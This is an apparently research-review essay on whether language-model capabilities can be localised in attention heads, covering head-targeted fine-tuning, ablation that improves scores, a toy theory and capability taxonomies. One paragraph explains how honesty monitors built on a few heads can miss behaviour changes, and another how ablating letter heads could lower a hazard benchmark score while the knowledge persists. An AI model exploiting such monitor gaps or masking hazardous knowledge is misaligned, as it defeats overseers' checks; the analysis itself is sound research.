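Changing the chosen heads led to scores 1 to 2 points higher than changing random ones in all three models, but the gain was not consistent across capabilities. In the 8-billion-parameter model, changing the chosen heads gave a score 1.7 points higher on GSM8K but 1.0 point lower on MATH, a harder set of problems. Chen and colleagues also reused the same heads with new training data. The chosen heads still gave better results than random heads on average, but in the 8-billion-parameter model random heads gave the higher mathematics score, 33.0 against 31.3.

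Both methods effectively choose heads by how much training would change them. This is a sensible way to find good places for tuning, but it gives little information about what the heads did beforehand. A head could change a lot in training because it was unimportant and therefore available for a new function.

### Constructive circuit amplification

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, came closer to what developers would want from localisation. They looked for the components that lead a model towards right answers in mathematics and trained only those. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level problems generated from templates, Gemma-2-2B's score rose by 11.4 points after they updated 1.59% of its components.

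First, they find the token where a solution goes wrong. For each problem they collect a right solution and a wrong one, one of which is the model's default answer. They give the model longer and longer beginnings of the other solution and let it finish each one. The pivotal token is the first one that switches the final answer between right and wrong. In one problem, 38 of 67 pupils are girls, and 6 of the girls are absent. After the words "6 girls were absent, but", the model gets the right answer if it continues with "the" and the wrong answer if it continues with "no".

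Second, they find the components that favour the right token. Each attention head has separate entries for its query, key and value weights, and each feed-forward neuron has one entry. An entry $m_i$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the component's output by $1 + m_i$, so a value of 1 doubles it. Training adjusts the entries to minimise

$$-(z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $z$ is the score that the model gives each of the two tokens. The second term makes every open entry costly, so that most of them end at zero.

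Third, they train only the weights of the selected components, for up to 50 steps, to make the model favour the right token.

Prakash and colleagues did not repeat the third step with random components, but they ran a version that skips the second step and trains every component on the same pivotal tokens. The table gives the gain in points on GSM-Symbolic. They trained LoRA on full solutions instead of pivotal tokens, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of choosing components.

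| Model | Share of components selected | Selected components only | Every component | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

Selecting components did not increase the average gain, which was 7.2 points with selection and 7.5 without, so most of the improvement must come from training on pivotal tokens. When those tokens were found by a cruder method, which takes the first point where the two solutions differ, selection reduced the gain in Gemma-2-2B from 9.1 points to 2.9. Selection also did not consistently protect other abilities. In one case, the score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, fell by 0.4 points with selection and 4.0 without, but in most cases training did little harm either way.

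The selection also involves many heads, despite the small percentages. In Gemma-2-2B, it includes the query weights of about 180 of the model's 208 heads. The percentages are small because the total includes every feed-forward neuron, and there are more than a thousand neurons for each head. The method's gains are real, but it is poor evidence that mathematical reasoning depends on a few heads.

In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) tuned weights chosen by tracing a task's circuit and, as a control, the same number of random weights. Over 16 comparisons, the average difference in score was −0.001. Both methods kept perplexity lower than tuning the whole model did, so the lower perplexity came from training fewer weights, not from their location.

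The choice mattered much more when Seth and colleagues removed components without retraining. They cut 30% of Llama-3.2-3B, using several methods to choose what to remove, and tested it on yes/no questions. The best circuit-based choice kept 98.6% of the original accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a random choice, although two other circuit-based choices did little or no better than random. Training can make up for a poor choice of location, but without it the model cannot adapt to losing an important part.

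### When the choice of heads matters

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare how flexible the edits are. The table shows how much of the improvement from chosen heads random heads also produced:

| Edit | Numbers trained | Share of the gain that random heads also gave |
|---|---|---|
| Simple steering (Wang and Veitch) | None | Often close to none |
| One gate per head, for languages (Liu and colleagues) | 14–20 | About a quarter |
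| One constant vector per head (Yin and colleagues) | About 4,000–6,000 | About nine-tenths |
| A vector of varying strength at 16 heads (Wang and Veitch) | Up to about 68,000 | Often all |

These experiments used different models and tasks, so the trend is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect. A gate can only scale a head's existing output, so it helps only if that output is already useful, whereas a trained vector can make the head output something new. The ALPS results don't fit the trend, because the chosen heads still did better than random ones even though training whole heads is very flexible. But in those experiments the feed-forward blocks had already learned much of the task, and training all the heads was no better than training a little over a tenth of them.

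The same contrast appears within a single set of models. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied five models that ask unnecessary questions, such as which draft to send when only one matches the request. In every model they found a direction in the residual stream that turned 72 to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions, while random directions changed at most 1 case in 74. They then tried to make the change permanent by fine-tuning either just the layers that had mattered or all layers, using the same data. Training only the layers that had mattered was reliably better than training all layers in one model, worse in three and inconsistent in the fifth. They wrote a rule in advance to predict where it would help and revised it once, but both versions failed.

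Scarce data should also make the choice of heads more important, because a few examples may not be enough to train a badly placed edit, but the evidence for this is thinner. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted robot-control models with 20 demonstrations per task. They selected the 20 heads whose outputs best identified moments that called for similar movements. With these heads, a robot put a marker in a mug in 80% of 40 trials. With 20 heads selected by a causal method, it succeeded in only 15%, about as often as without any tuning. However, Mitra and colleagues also trained the feed-forward blocks that accompany the selected heads, and success fell to 10% when they trained only the heads' queries. Selecting heads may therefore have helped mainly by picking the right layers. None of these comparisons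 included random heads.

Choosing which heads to change can also reduce side effects. In the ALPS experiments, models lost much of their general knowledge after training on a narrower task. They scored 2 to 4 points higher on two tests of that knowledge when the training changed the chosen heads rather than random ones. For steering, *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that shifting a few heads that control style did much less unrelated damage than shifting the whole residual stream.

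*LocUS* (2026) suggests why probes may not be the best way to pick heads for steering. Probing ranks heads by how well a property, such as whether a text is toxic, can be predicted from their output. Many heads carry this information, but only a few write strongly in the relevant direction. In most settings, selecting heads by how strongly they write in that direction worked better than Li and colleagues' method. Spreading the same shift over all the heads damaged the model's general knowledge.

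Steering heads that are good for steering can also have worse side effects than steering random heads. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) steered 1 to 12 heads in models that answer questions about images, to help them with relations such as left and right. Steering random heads did not reproduce the improvement, and in most cases the gains were within the normal variation between runs. But steering the chosen heads did more harm to the models' general ability to answer questions about images. Presumably it helped with directions partly because these heads affect much of what the model does with an image.

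### What a comparison with random heads can show

If editing random heads works as well as editing the chosen ones, a successful edit is not evidence for or against the behaviour being located at the chosen heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, L16H21 and L15H13 move numbers to the end of an arithmetic problem. Training an unrelated head might improve the model's arithmetic just as much as training these two, but these two would still move the numbers. Wang and Veitch therefore go too far when they write that truthfulness does not appear to be localisable. To test that, they would have to ablate the heads and see whether the model became less truthful.

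The chosen heads could work better than random ones for reasons other than having the capability. They may write in directions that affect later layers, or sit in layers that are easy to train. To rule this out, researchers would need to draw several random sets of heads from the same layers, find a suitable learning rate for each set, and swap heads between tasks as Yin and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues have proposed tuning only the heads that correspond to a capability. Based on the LoFiT results, this might beat tuning random heads by a few points on some tasks, but most of the improvement would come from the tuning itself rather than the choice of heads. It would then be mostly wrong to say the model improved because tuning strengthened its "mathematics heads", even if the probes were accurate.

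Wang and Veitch's finding also matters for anyone who hopes to check a model's honesty by monitoring a small set of heads. Changing an unrelated head can alter how truthful the model's answers are, so the monitored heads may look normal while the model's behaviour changes. Monitoring would work only if the behaviour depended on those heads in a way that no other part of the model could bypass.

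## Why can removing heads improve a task?

Unlike a trained vector, ablation can't give a head anything new to write. If a model scores higher with a head switched off, what the head normally writes must have been doing some harm, at least compared with writing nothing. In October 2026, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter went looking for small sets of such heads, one task at a time, in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*

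### Searching for heads to remove

They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters each: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face. Each has 576 or 672 heads. For each model and task, the search used a discovery set, usually of 2,000 questions, none of which appeared in the final test.

The search first zeroes each head alone and ranks the heads by how much accuracy rises. Ties go to the head whose removal spoils fewer right answers. The search then tries every set of one, two or three heads from the top ten, which makes 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 sets. It has already tested the ten single heads, so for SmolLM3 it takes 576 + 165 = 741 runs through the discovery set. The researchers then fixed the best set of heads and scored it on the test questions. This separate test is essential because the best of 741 candidates would look good on the discovery set by luck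 alone.

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the removal, with the net gain in correct answers in brackets. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about short passages, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Task | Test questions | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 70.4 → 83.5 (131) | 89.5 → 90.9 (14) | 68.0 → 74.3 (63) |
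| BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.6 → 84.9 (77) | 80.2 → 82.4 (70) | 78.7 → 81.3 (83) |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.8 → 77.1 (130) | 75.0 → 76.7 (164) | 71.6 → 73.8 (215) |
| MBPP (code) | 500 | 50.4 → 52.0 (8) | 60.4 → 62.2 (9) | 47.8 → 53.0 (26) |

The gains range from 1.29 to 13.10 points. The smallest, on HellaSwag, amounts to 130 questions, but a gain of 1.6 points on MBPP is only 8 exercises, which makes it less certain. Suppose that removing the heads changes the result on $n$ questions, and that each change is equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The net change then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. A net gain of 8 reaches two standard deviations only if at most 16 results changed, for example 12 corrected and 4 spoiled. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter don't report how many changed, so the two smallest gains on MBPP, and perhaps Qwen's 14 extra sums, could be chance, though SmolLM3's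 131 extra sums are too many for that.

They ran the search on one discovery set per task and acknowledge that another sample might have led to different heads or gains. The search can also miss heads that help only when removed together, because it selects the top ten by testing each head on its own.

### Earlier cases

Several groups had already improved models by removing attention heads. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from their translation model, the four significant improvements were only 0.15 to 0.24 BLEU each.

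Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four models and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 fairly hard mathematics problems in seven subjects. Removing one head from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised its accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. But they picked the best head using the same problems they scored it on. With dozens of heads to try and only about 70 problems per subject on average, removing the best one would probably appear to help even if no removal really did. They then trained a system to choose which head to remove for each new question, and this worked better than removing random heads. However, if the best head to remove depends on the question, it is hard to call any one head bad for mathematics.

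*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports larger effects in StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the heads' attention patterns whether the model would complete Java code correctly. They then zeroed the heads that mattered most to the classifier and tested the model on 1,000 predictions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. In the best case, this corrected 271 more predictions than it spoiled. The gain would be smaller in ordinary use if most predictions were already right, because there would be fewer to correct. Oddly, removing heads helped whether the classifier associated them with right or wrong predictions. The researchers guess that several circuits compete to make the prediction and that removing a few heads resolves the competition, but they leave this for future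 research.

Two other studies began with a specific conflict in mind. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, worked with XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. They had trained it, on English examples only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that heads specialised for some languages add noise in others, and scored each head by its Shapley value:

$$\varphi_h = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\,V(S \cup \{h\}) - V(S)\,\right]$$

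Here $S$ is a random set of other heads and $V$ is the model's accuracy with only that set switched on. The value is the average change in accuracy from switching on head $h$. Unlike testing heads one at a time, it accounts for how they combine, but calculating it took several days on one GPU.

Removing the four to nine heads with clearly negative values raised accuracy on separate test data by an average of 1.6 points across 15 languages. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it in every language except Swahili. The biggest gain was on a different task, labelling parts of speech in Chinese, where accuracy rose from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing random heads raised it to 55.3%, so about two-fifths of that gain did not depend on which heads were removed.

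One head in the sixth layer had a positive value for Swahili and a negative one for the other 14 languages. When Held and Yang removed the four heads that were harmful in English, including this one, accuracy rose in every language but Swahili, where it fell by 0.1 points. That loss is too small to prove anything, though it is in the direction we would expect if there were a conflict between languages.

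*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows the conflict much more plainly. The researchers told models that the capital of France is Rome and then asked what the capital was. In the later layers, some heads retrieve "Paris" from what the model learned in training, and others copy "Rome" from the prompt. With all its heads, LLaMA2-7B answered such questions from memory 46% of the time and from the prompt 54% of the time. Removing the heads that copy from the prompt changed this to 98% from memory and 1% from the prompt, and removing the heads that retrieve from memory changed it to 2% and 97%. Each removal makes the model much better at answering from one source by making it nearly incapable of answering from the other.

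### Two tasks that disagree

A conflict explains why a head might hurt one task, but not why its harmful contribution would sit in a head that can be removed without losing much else. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter studied this in a toy model with three attention heads. Its inputs $U$, $V$ and $W$ are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and it has to learn two tasks:

$$\text{Task A: } Y = bV \qquad\qquad \text{Task B: } Y = aU + cW$$

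The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive. $U$ is present in the input for both tasks, but only task B needs it.

The model's prediction works out as a weighted sum, $w_U U + w_V V + w_W W$, in which each weight adds up the contributions of the three heads. ($W$ is zero in task A, and $V$ is zero in task B.) The average squared errors on the two tasks are

$$R_A = w_U^2 + (w_V - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_U - a)^2 + (w_W - c)^2$$

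Training on both tasks equally sets $w_V = b$ and $w_W = c$, which are the correct values. The best value of $w_U$ is 0 for task A and $a$ for task B, so training settles on $a/2$. That leaves an error of $a^2/4$ on each task.

Suppose one head carries all of $U$ and nothing else. Ablating it sets $w_U$ to 0. Task A's error falls from $a^2/4$ to 0, and task B's rises from $a^2/4$ to $a^2$. The total error doubles, so removing the head would not have helped in training, but anyone who measured only task A would see an improvement.

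The result depends on how the heads share the work. With $a = 2$ and $b = c = 3$, the errors are:

| What the experimenter removes | Error on task A | Error on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A head that carries only $U$ | 0 | 4 |
| A head that carries $U$ and $V$ | 9 | 4 |
| One of three heads that each carry a third of everything | 1.4 | 2.8 |

In the last two cases, removing the head makes both tasks worse. All these arrangements give the same predictions before the removal, so the training objective doesn't favour one over another.

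### How training gives a feature to one head

The first of the paper's two main theorems shows that gradient descent nevertheless concentrates each feature in a single head. For each feature, a head has four trainable numbers, $q$, $k$, $v$ and $o$, and contributes

$$o\,v\,\tanh(qk)$$

to the feature's weight. All four start at small random values of about size $\alpha$. At first, each number grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. Growth is therefore very slow while the numbers are tiny and speeds up sharply as they get larger, so a head with a slightly luckier start takes off well before the others. Once it has brought the feature's weight to the right value, there is no error left to make the other heads grow. Their contributions stay at around $\alpha^4$, which is one hundred-millionth if $\alpha$ is 0.01.

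Each head is equally likely to win each feature, and the second theorem uses this to calculate how often removing a head will help. The head that wins $U$ has a 2/3 chance of not winning $V$ and the same chance of not winning $W$, so it carries $U$ alone with probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. This figure is too low if the only aim is to improve task A. Task A doesn't use $W$, so a head that carries both $U$ and $W$ can also be removed, which raises the chance of a helpful removal to at least 2/3.

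These proofs need strong simplifications. The weight matrices are diagonal, so features can't mix inside a head. The initial values must be small enough, the data have no noise, and the researchers supply the features rather than having the model learn them. Real heads also handle many more features. If task A needed ten useful features instead of one, and the model still had three heads, the head that won $U$ would have none of the ten only $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 2%, of the time. More heads would raise that chance, but Kissane and colleagues estimate that most heads in GPT-2 small do several things, which suggests that few heads can be removed without losing something useful.

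The two tasks conflict partly because the toy model is so simple. Each input shows which task it belongs to, because $V$ is missing in one task and $W$ in the other. A model with a feed-forward block could learn to use $U$ only when $W$ is present, and would then make no errors on either task. Language models can usually distinguish arithmetic from a story, so they would need to trade performance on one for performance on the other only where they lack the capacity or training to handle the two separately.

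### Does this happen in language models?

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter present the theory as one possible mechanism, and say that it does not identify the cause of the gains in their three language models. If the removed heads were compromises between tasks, removing them should lower the score on another task, which would be easy to check. The paper reports each ablated model's score only on the task its heads were removed to improve. Running each of the twelve ablated models on the other three test sets would be a start, although the drop might be on a task outside the four.

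This kind of trade-off is well understood for L10H7, the head in GPT-2 small that makes the right name less likely in sentences about Mary and John. A search that used only those sentences would remove it, but *Copy Suppression* shows that the head lowers the model's error on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 detects this, attends back to the first "love" and makes it less likely, which raises the probability of other words such as "war". This function accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Training kept the head because it usually helps, even though it hurts on this narrow task.

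Some of the twelve gains may reflect a change in how the model answers rather than greater ability. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) looks for heads that attend to the word "no" in the instructions even when the model has the information needed to answer "yes" correctly. Removing such a head could raise a BoolQ score without improving the model's reading. Comparing the share of "yes" answers before and after the removal would reveal this. SmolLM3's large gain on Arithmetic needs a similar check. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but the researchers tested it with this feature off. The removed heads might have been pushing it towards an explanation when the test required a number.

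*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) shows how misleading such scores can be. Switching off supposed "bias heads" in the final layer of a Llama model seemed to reduce unfair answers, but 31% of the output had become impossible to classify. Whenever switching off a set of heads left the output usable, the answers became slightly less fair. An unchanged or better score can also hide a large change elsewhere. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant heads cut the amount of memorised text that three models reproduced by 44 to 94%, while their general ability to predict text stayed the same or improved. A test of general ability alone would have missed this welcome side effect.

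It is also unclear whether the gains depend on replacing the head's output with zero. Replacing it with the head's average output would test this. If the gains remained, the head's response to particular questions must have been causing errors. If they disappeared, the problem was the head's constant output, and a small fixed adjustment elsewhere in the model might work just as well.

Removing heads is an attractive way to improve a model because it changes at most three heads, needs no training, and is easy to undo. Nothing else in the model's weights changes, so the improvement can be attributed to the removal in a way that it can't be with data selection. But the method is only partly interpretable, because a developer who used it would know where the improvement was made but not why it worked. Ablation alone can't show what the removed heads were computing, and Nguyen, Bair and Kolter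 don't list the heads they removed.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) came closer to a full explanation by starting from a known fault, which is that models tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt. If the prompt mentions that Paris is part of France and then asks which country Tokyo is in, "Paris is part of France" becomes a much more likely reply. Liu and Chu trained on/off gates to find the heads behind this tendency, and found that 2 to 4% of heads were involved across many kinds of fact. In six models, switching these heads off roughly halved the effect, while switching off the same number of random heads barely changed it.

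Removing the heads raised average accuracy on questions preceded by such a sentence from 60.7% to 64.5%, while removing random heads lowered it to 58.8%. The reason for the gain is therefore fairly clear, since the heads promote text from the prompt and the model makes fewer mistakes without them when that text is a distraction. Liu and Chu also found that removing the heads lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on the same kind of question with no sentence in front of it.

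## Can the method reach capabilities outside its fixed list?

Zhao and colleagues start from five capabilities that they defined in advance, whereas a search for heads to remove can start from any dataset. They argue that complex tasks break down into combinations of the five, so the approach extends to "unseen capabilities". That phrase covers abilities that the model has but the list omits, such as writing rhymes. Some of the model's heads probably matter for rhyming, and the list may or may not help anyone to find them. The phrase also covers tasks that the model can't do at all, for which there may be no heads to find by any method. Zhao and colleagues' evidence concerns only abilities that the model already has.

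### Eight combinations for 57 subjects

When Zhao and colleagues matched MMLU's 57 subjects to their capabilities by hand, they ended up with eight combinations:

| Capabilities | Subjects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 24 | Formal logic, moral disputes, jurisprudence |
| Scientific reasoning | 10 | Anatomy, college medicine, business ethics |
| Mathematical and scientific reasoning | 9 | College physics, econometrics |
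| Mathematical reasoning | 4 | Abstract algebra |
| Mathematical and commonsense reasoning | 3 | Machine learning, professional accounting |
| Reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning | 3 | High-school history |
| Reading comprehension and professional expertise | 2 | Professional law, professional medicine |
| Professional expertise | 2 | International law, professional psychology |

Several of these choices are hard to defend. Formal logic is about which conclusions follow from premises, but its heads come from probes trained to distinguish true answers from popular misconceptions. Business ethics is classed as science, and moral disputes as common sense. College medicine is not matched with professional expertise, although that capability's dataset contains medical questions.

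Every subject had to be assigned to capabilities on the list, so this exercise could not have revealed a missing one. A direct test of the claim would be to search for the heads that matter for physics and check whether they are mostly the heads for mathematics and science. Zhao and colleagues instead showed that data chosen with the combined heads led to better scores, which is much weaker evidence.

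### Gemini's assignments

Zhao and colleagues recognised that their assignments were subjective, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat the exercise from the subjects' names alone. Its assignments overlapped with theirs by about 65%. If this means that 65% of the subjects received the same combination, the two sets matched on about 37 subjects. Random assignment with the same mix of combinations would have matched on about 14, so Gemini's assignments reflect a view of what the subjects require that is similar to the researchers'.

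The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B scored on MMLU after tuning on data selected in each way, in per cent:

| Selection | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 55.1 | 59.7 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 65.1 |
| Heads, Gemini's assignments | 55.7 | 60.3 | 75.8 | 71.8 | 65.4 |
| Heads, manual assignments | 57.0 | 61.1 | 76.0 | 71.7 | 65.9 |

Zhao and colleagues read this as a sign of robustness, because about a third of the assignments changed, nobody with expertise was involved, and the score still beat LESS. But the lead over LESS fell by more than half, from 0.8 points to 0.3, so one could equally say that the method depends on good human judgement. Both readings assume that the differences are real, but they come from single runs, and gaps of this size could easily be chance. It is also odd that Gemini's assignments lowered the score most in STEM, by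 1.3 points, when leaving out the heads altogether in LLaMA2-7B lowered the STEM score by only 0.1.

The method helps little with new capabilities, whether or not it matters which heads are assigned to which capability. If it matters, a developer has to know what a new task requires before using the method. If it doesn't, heads for the wrong capability work about as well as heads for the right one, which makes it hard to claim that each set of heads corresponds to a particular capability.

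### Whose list?

Other groups have used different lists:

| Work | Categories | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Mathematics, reading, common sense, science, professional expertise | 8 billion parameters |
| Ma and colleagues | Retrieval, recall, semantics, syntax, calculation, logic, inference, decision-making | 9 billion |
| Bair and colleagues | Mathematics, code, swearing, rhyming | 14 billion |
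| *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* | Mathematics, code, language skills | About 3 billion |

Only mathematics appears in all four, and Ma and colleagues include only calculation. Papers can also classify the same dataset differently. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* uses BoolQ and HellaSwag to measure "language skills", but Bair and colleagues had used both to test general ability.

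Ma and colleagues took their list from cognitive science. They admit that eight functions may not cover everything a model can do, and that a reasoning step may need several functions, although each step in their data has only one label. Their results suggest that some distinctions are too fine. The rankings of heads for logic, inference and decision-making were similar, while the rankings for calculation were distinct in the Llama and Qwen models. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) instead proposes 91 subskills, arranged in three layers because some capabilities may support others.

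### Categories derived from data

Factor analysis can avoid the need to choose a list by looking for a few hidden variables that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier analyses. One found a similar general factor, and the other found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) in a sample of only 29 models. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) instead tested categories of human ability, using more than 80 models and 37 benchmarks. It found that these categories describe only some capabilities of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters,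 and that the fit changes with size.

These results provide little evidence about heads, because they compare models with one another. A general factor could arise because bigger, better-trained models do better at everything, however each one is organised inside. Similarly, more expensive phones tend to have both better screens and better cameras, though these are separate parts.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, instead used activity inside the models. For each of 22 tasks, they measured how far each head's activity departed from its average over all the tasks, and they grouped tasks with similar profiles. In nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, the clearest division was between formal tasks, such as matching brackets, and everything else. The finest division that was stable across all nine models had five groups: formal tasks, short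 completions, reading comprehension, factual retrieval and multiple-choice selection.

Zhao and colleagues also have five categories, but only reading comprehension appears on both lists. The ARC benchmark's school science questions grouped with HellaSwag and a test of everyday physical knowledge rather than forming a science group, apparently because all of them require choosing among options. CommonsenseQA, a dataset named after one of Zhao and colleagues' five capabilities, grouped with different datasets in different models. However, these profiles show which heads are active, not which the model needs. Similar profiles also don't mean that two models use heads in the same positions.

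Grouping tasks by how interventions affect them is more likely to identify science as a capability. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) altered the attention in one layer at a time in models that process images and text, and grouped tasks by how their scores changed. Of the seven groups, one contained astronomy, chemistry and scientific reasoning, and another contained quantitative tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared tasks by which connections in the model they share. Tasks about the rules of language and tasks that use language for something else formed partly separate groups, though one task about comparing numbers ended up in the wrong group.

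The number of categories also depends on the level of detail. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B into a number of modules that the researchers chose. With 10 modules, one was for writing, but with 20, there were separate modules for creative, formal and professional writing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped individual examples without any task labels. Every group contained examples of only one task, but many contained only one variant of it, such as sentences with three people instead of two. None of these methods has produced a list that the others reproduce. The division between formal tasks and the rest is perhaps the best candidate for a natural one, but it is far too coarse to guide the improvement of a model.

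### Hazardous knowledge and the letters A to D

The search can find heads that handle a dataset's format rather than a capability. This happened when Bair and colleagues applied it to WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects were weak and the heads for the three subjects overlapped. In the two smaller Llama models, all three subjects depended on the same one or two heads as MMLU. Removing one of these heads did not change the average score on HellaSwag, BoolQ and the harder ARC questions.

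ARC also tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so these heads can't be handling the format as a whole. Test software commonly scores the answer letter on MMLU but compares the probabilities of the full answers on ARC, so the heads may connect an answer to its letter. If so, removing one to make a model safer would make the model's hazard score fall sharply, but the model might still explain the same facts in prose.

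Heads that do this job exist in at least one much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and found "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Together with 13 feed-forward blocks, 32 of the model's 5,120 heads supplied 80% of the direct support for the right letter.

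The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla could not do this. It scored 26% on MMLU when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers. It also failed a test that required no knowledge, only picking the letter next to a given word. An ablation search for letter heads in this model would find nothing, because removing heads could hardly lower a score that is already near chance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the skill because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the skill is hard to learn. If they are right, the remedy is to train on more such questions, and nobody could have learned that from a map of the heads.

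Bair and colleagues suggest that small models rely on shared heads for the format, and that heads for specific knowledge emerge only in larger models. Their evidence for the second claim is weak, since they found no heads with a large effect on WMDP in the 8-billion-parameter model. That model may simply have several letter heads that can substitute for one another.

A map can also go out of date when a model gains new skills. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared the components that matter for mathematical reasoning before and after further training. Training on worked reasoning added many heads to the original circuit, while reinforcement learning added few. It is less certain that the models need the new heads. Removing 5 to 10 of them from a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, but in the 7-billion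 version the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these are changes of one and four problems.

### Heads found on one task and tried on another

Compressed sensing, the gates of Nam and colleagues, and the search for heads to remove all need only a dataset and a way to score the model on it. With a few hundred logic problems, a researcher could look for the heads that matter for formal logic without deciding whether logic is a kind of common sense. But each task needs a new search, and the dataset, including its format and quirks, defines the capability. These methods would be more widely useful if heads found on one task also mattered for others.

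*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative evidence on this. The researchers gave Llama-70B a list of items and asked it, for example, to find the fruit. Each attention head forms a query, a vector that is compared with the earlier tokens to determine where the head attends. The researchers found 79 heads, under 2% of the total, whose queries specify what to look for. When they copied these queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into one asking for a vehicle, the model usually picked the fruit.

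They had located the heads with questions about kinds of object, and then tried the same heads on other questions:

| What the question asks for | How often pasting changed the choice as intended |
|---|---|
| A kind of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| A landmark in a given country | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| A word that rhymes | 4% |

The heads that select an item by profession are therefore largely the same ones that select it by kind, but selecting by rhyme needs something else. Selection heads also failed when the task was to count the matching items, although heads found for counting partly worked for selection. Pasting had almost no effect when the question came before the list, because the model could mark each item as a match while reading it. How well heads transferred depended on the operation, the kind of information and the layout of the prompt,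 and none of this could have been predicted from a label such as "commonsense reasoning".

Harmful heads also transfer to new tasks to some extent. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 8 to 10 heads per model whose removal often corrects errors in long chains of reasoning. They trained a small model on five tasks to choose which head to switch off, then tested it on two new tasks, counting objects and a coding problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, it chose a head that fixed the error 80% of the time on the training tasks and 53% on the new ones. In LLaMA3-8B, the rate fell from 81% to 36%. The full method raised accuracy on the new tasks in seven of eight cases, but each test had only about 100 questions, and the paper did not compare against random heads on these two tasks.

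### Larger models, longer tasks and fewer attention heads

The capability studies in the table of lists cover models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* studies a slightly larger code model, with 15 billion. The work on Chinchilla and Llama-70B shows that experiments on single heads are feasible in models several times larger. But those experiments studied narrow operations, such as picking a letter or an item from a list, so we can't infer from them whether five heads would still account for half of a 70-billion-parameter model's score in mathematics.

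The tasks are also short. Most require a word, a number, a small function or a worked solution to a school problem. Applying the same methods to an agent that works for hours would take a lot of computing time. Bair and colleagues ran 100 tests on 100 problems each, or 10,000 attempts, which would take 10,000 hours if each attempt lasted an hour.

Long tasks could also make heads look more important than they are. Suppose an agent must complete 200 steps and succeeds at each with a probability of 99.9%. It finishes the task 82% of the time. If removing a head lowers the probability per step to 99.5%, the agent finishes only 37% of the time. The drop of 0.4 points per step is too small to notice on a single question, but it lowers the completion rate by 45 points. Many heads might have per-step effects of that size.

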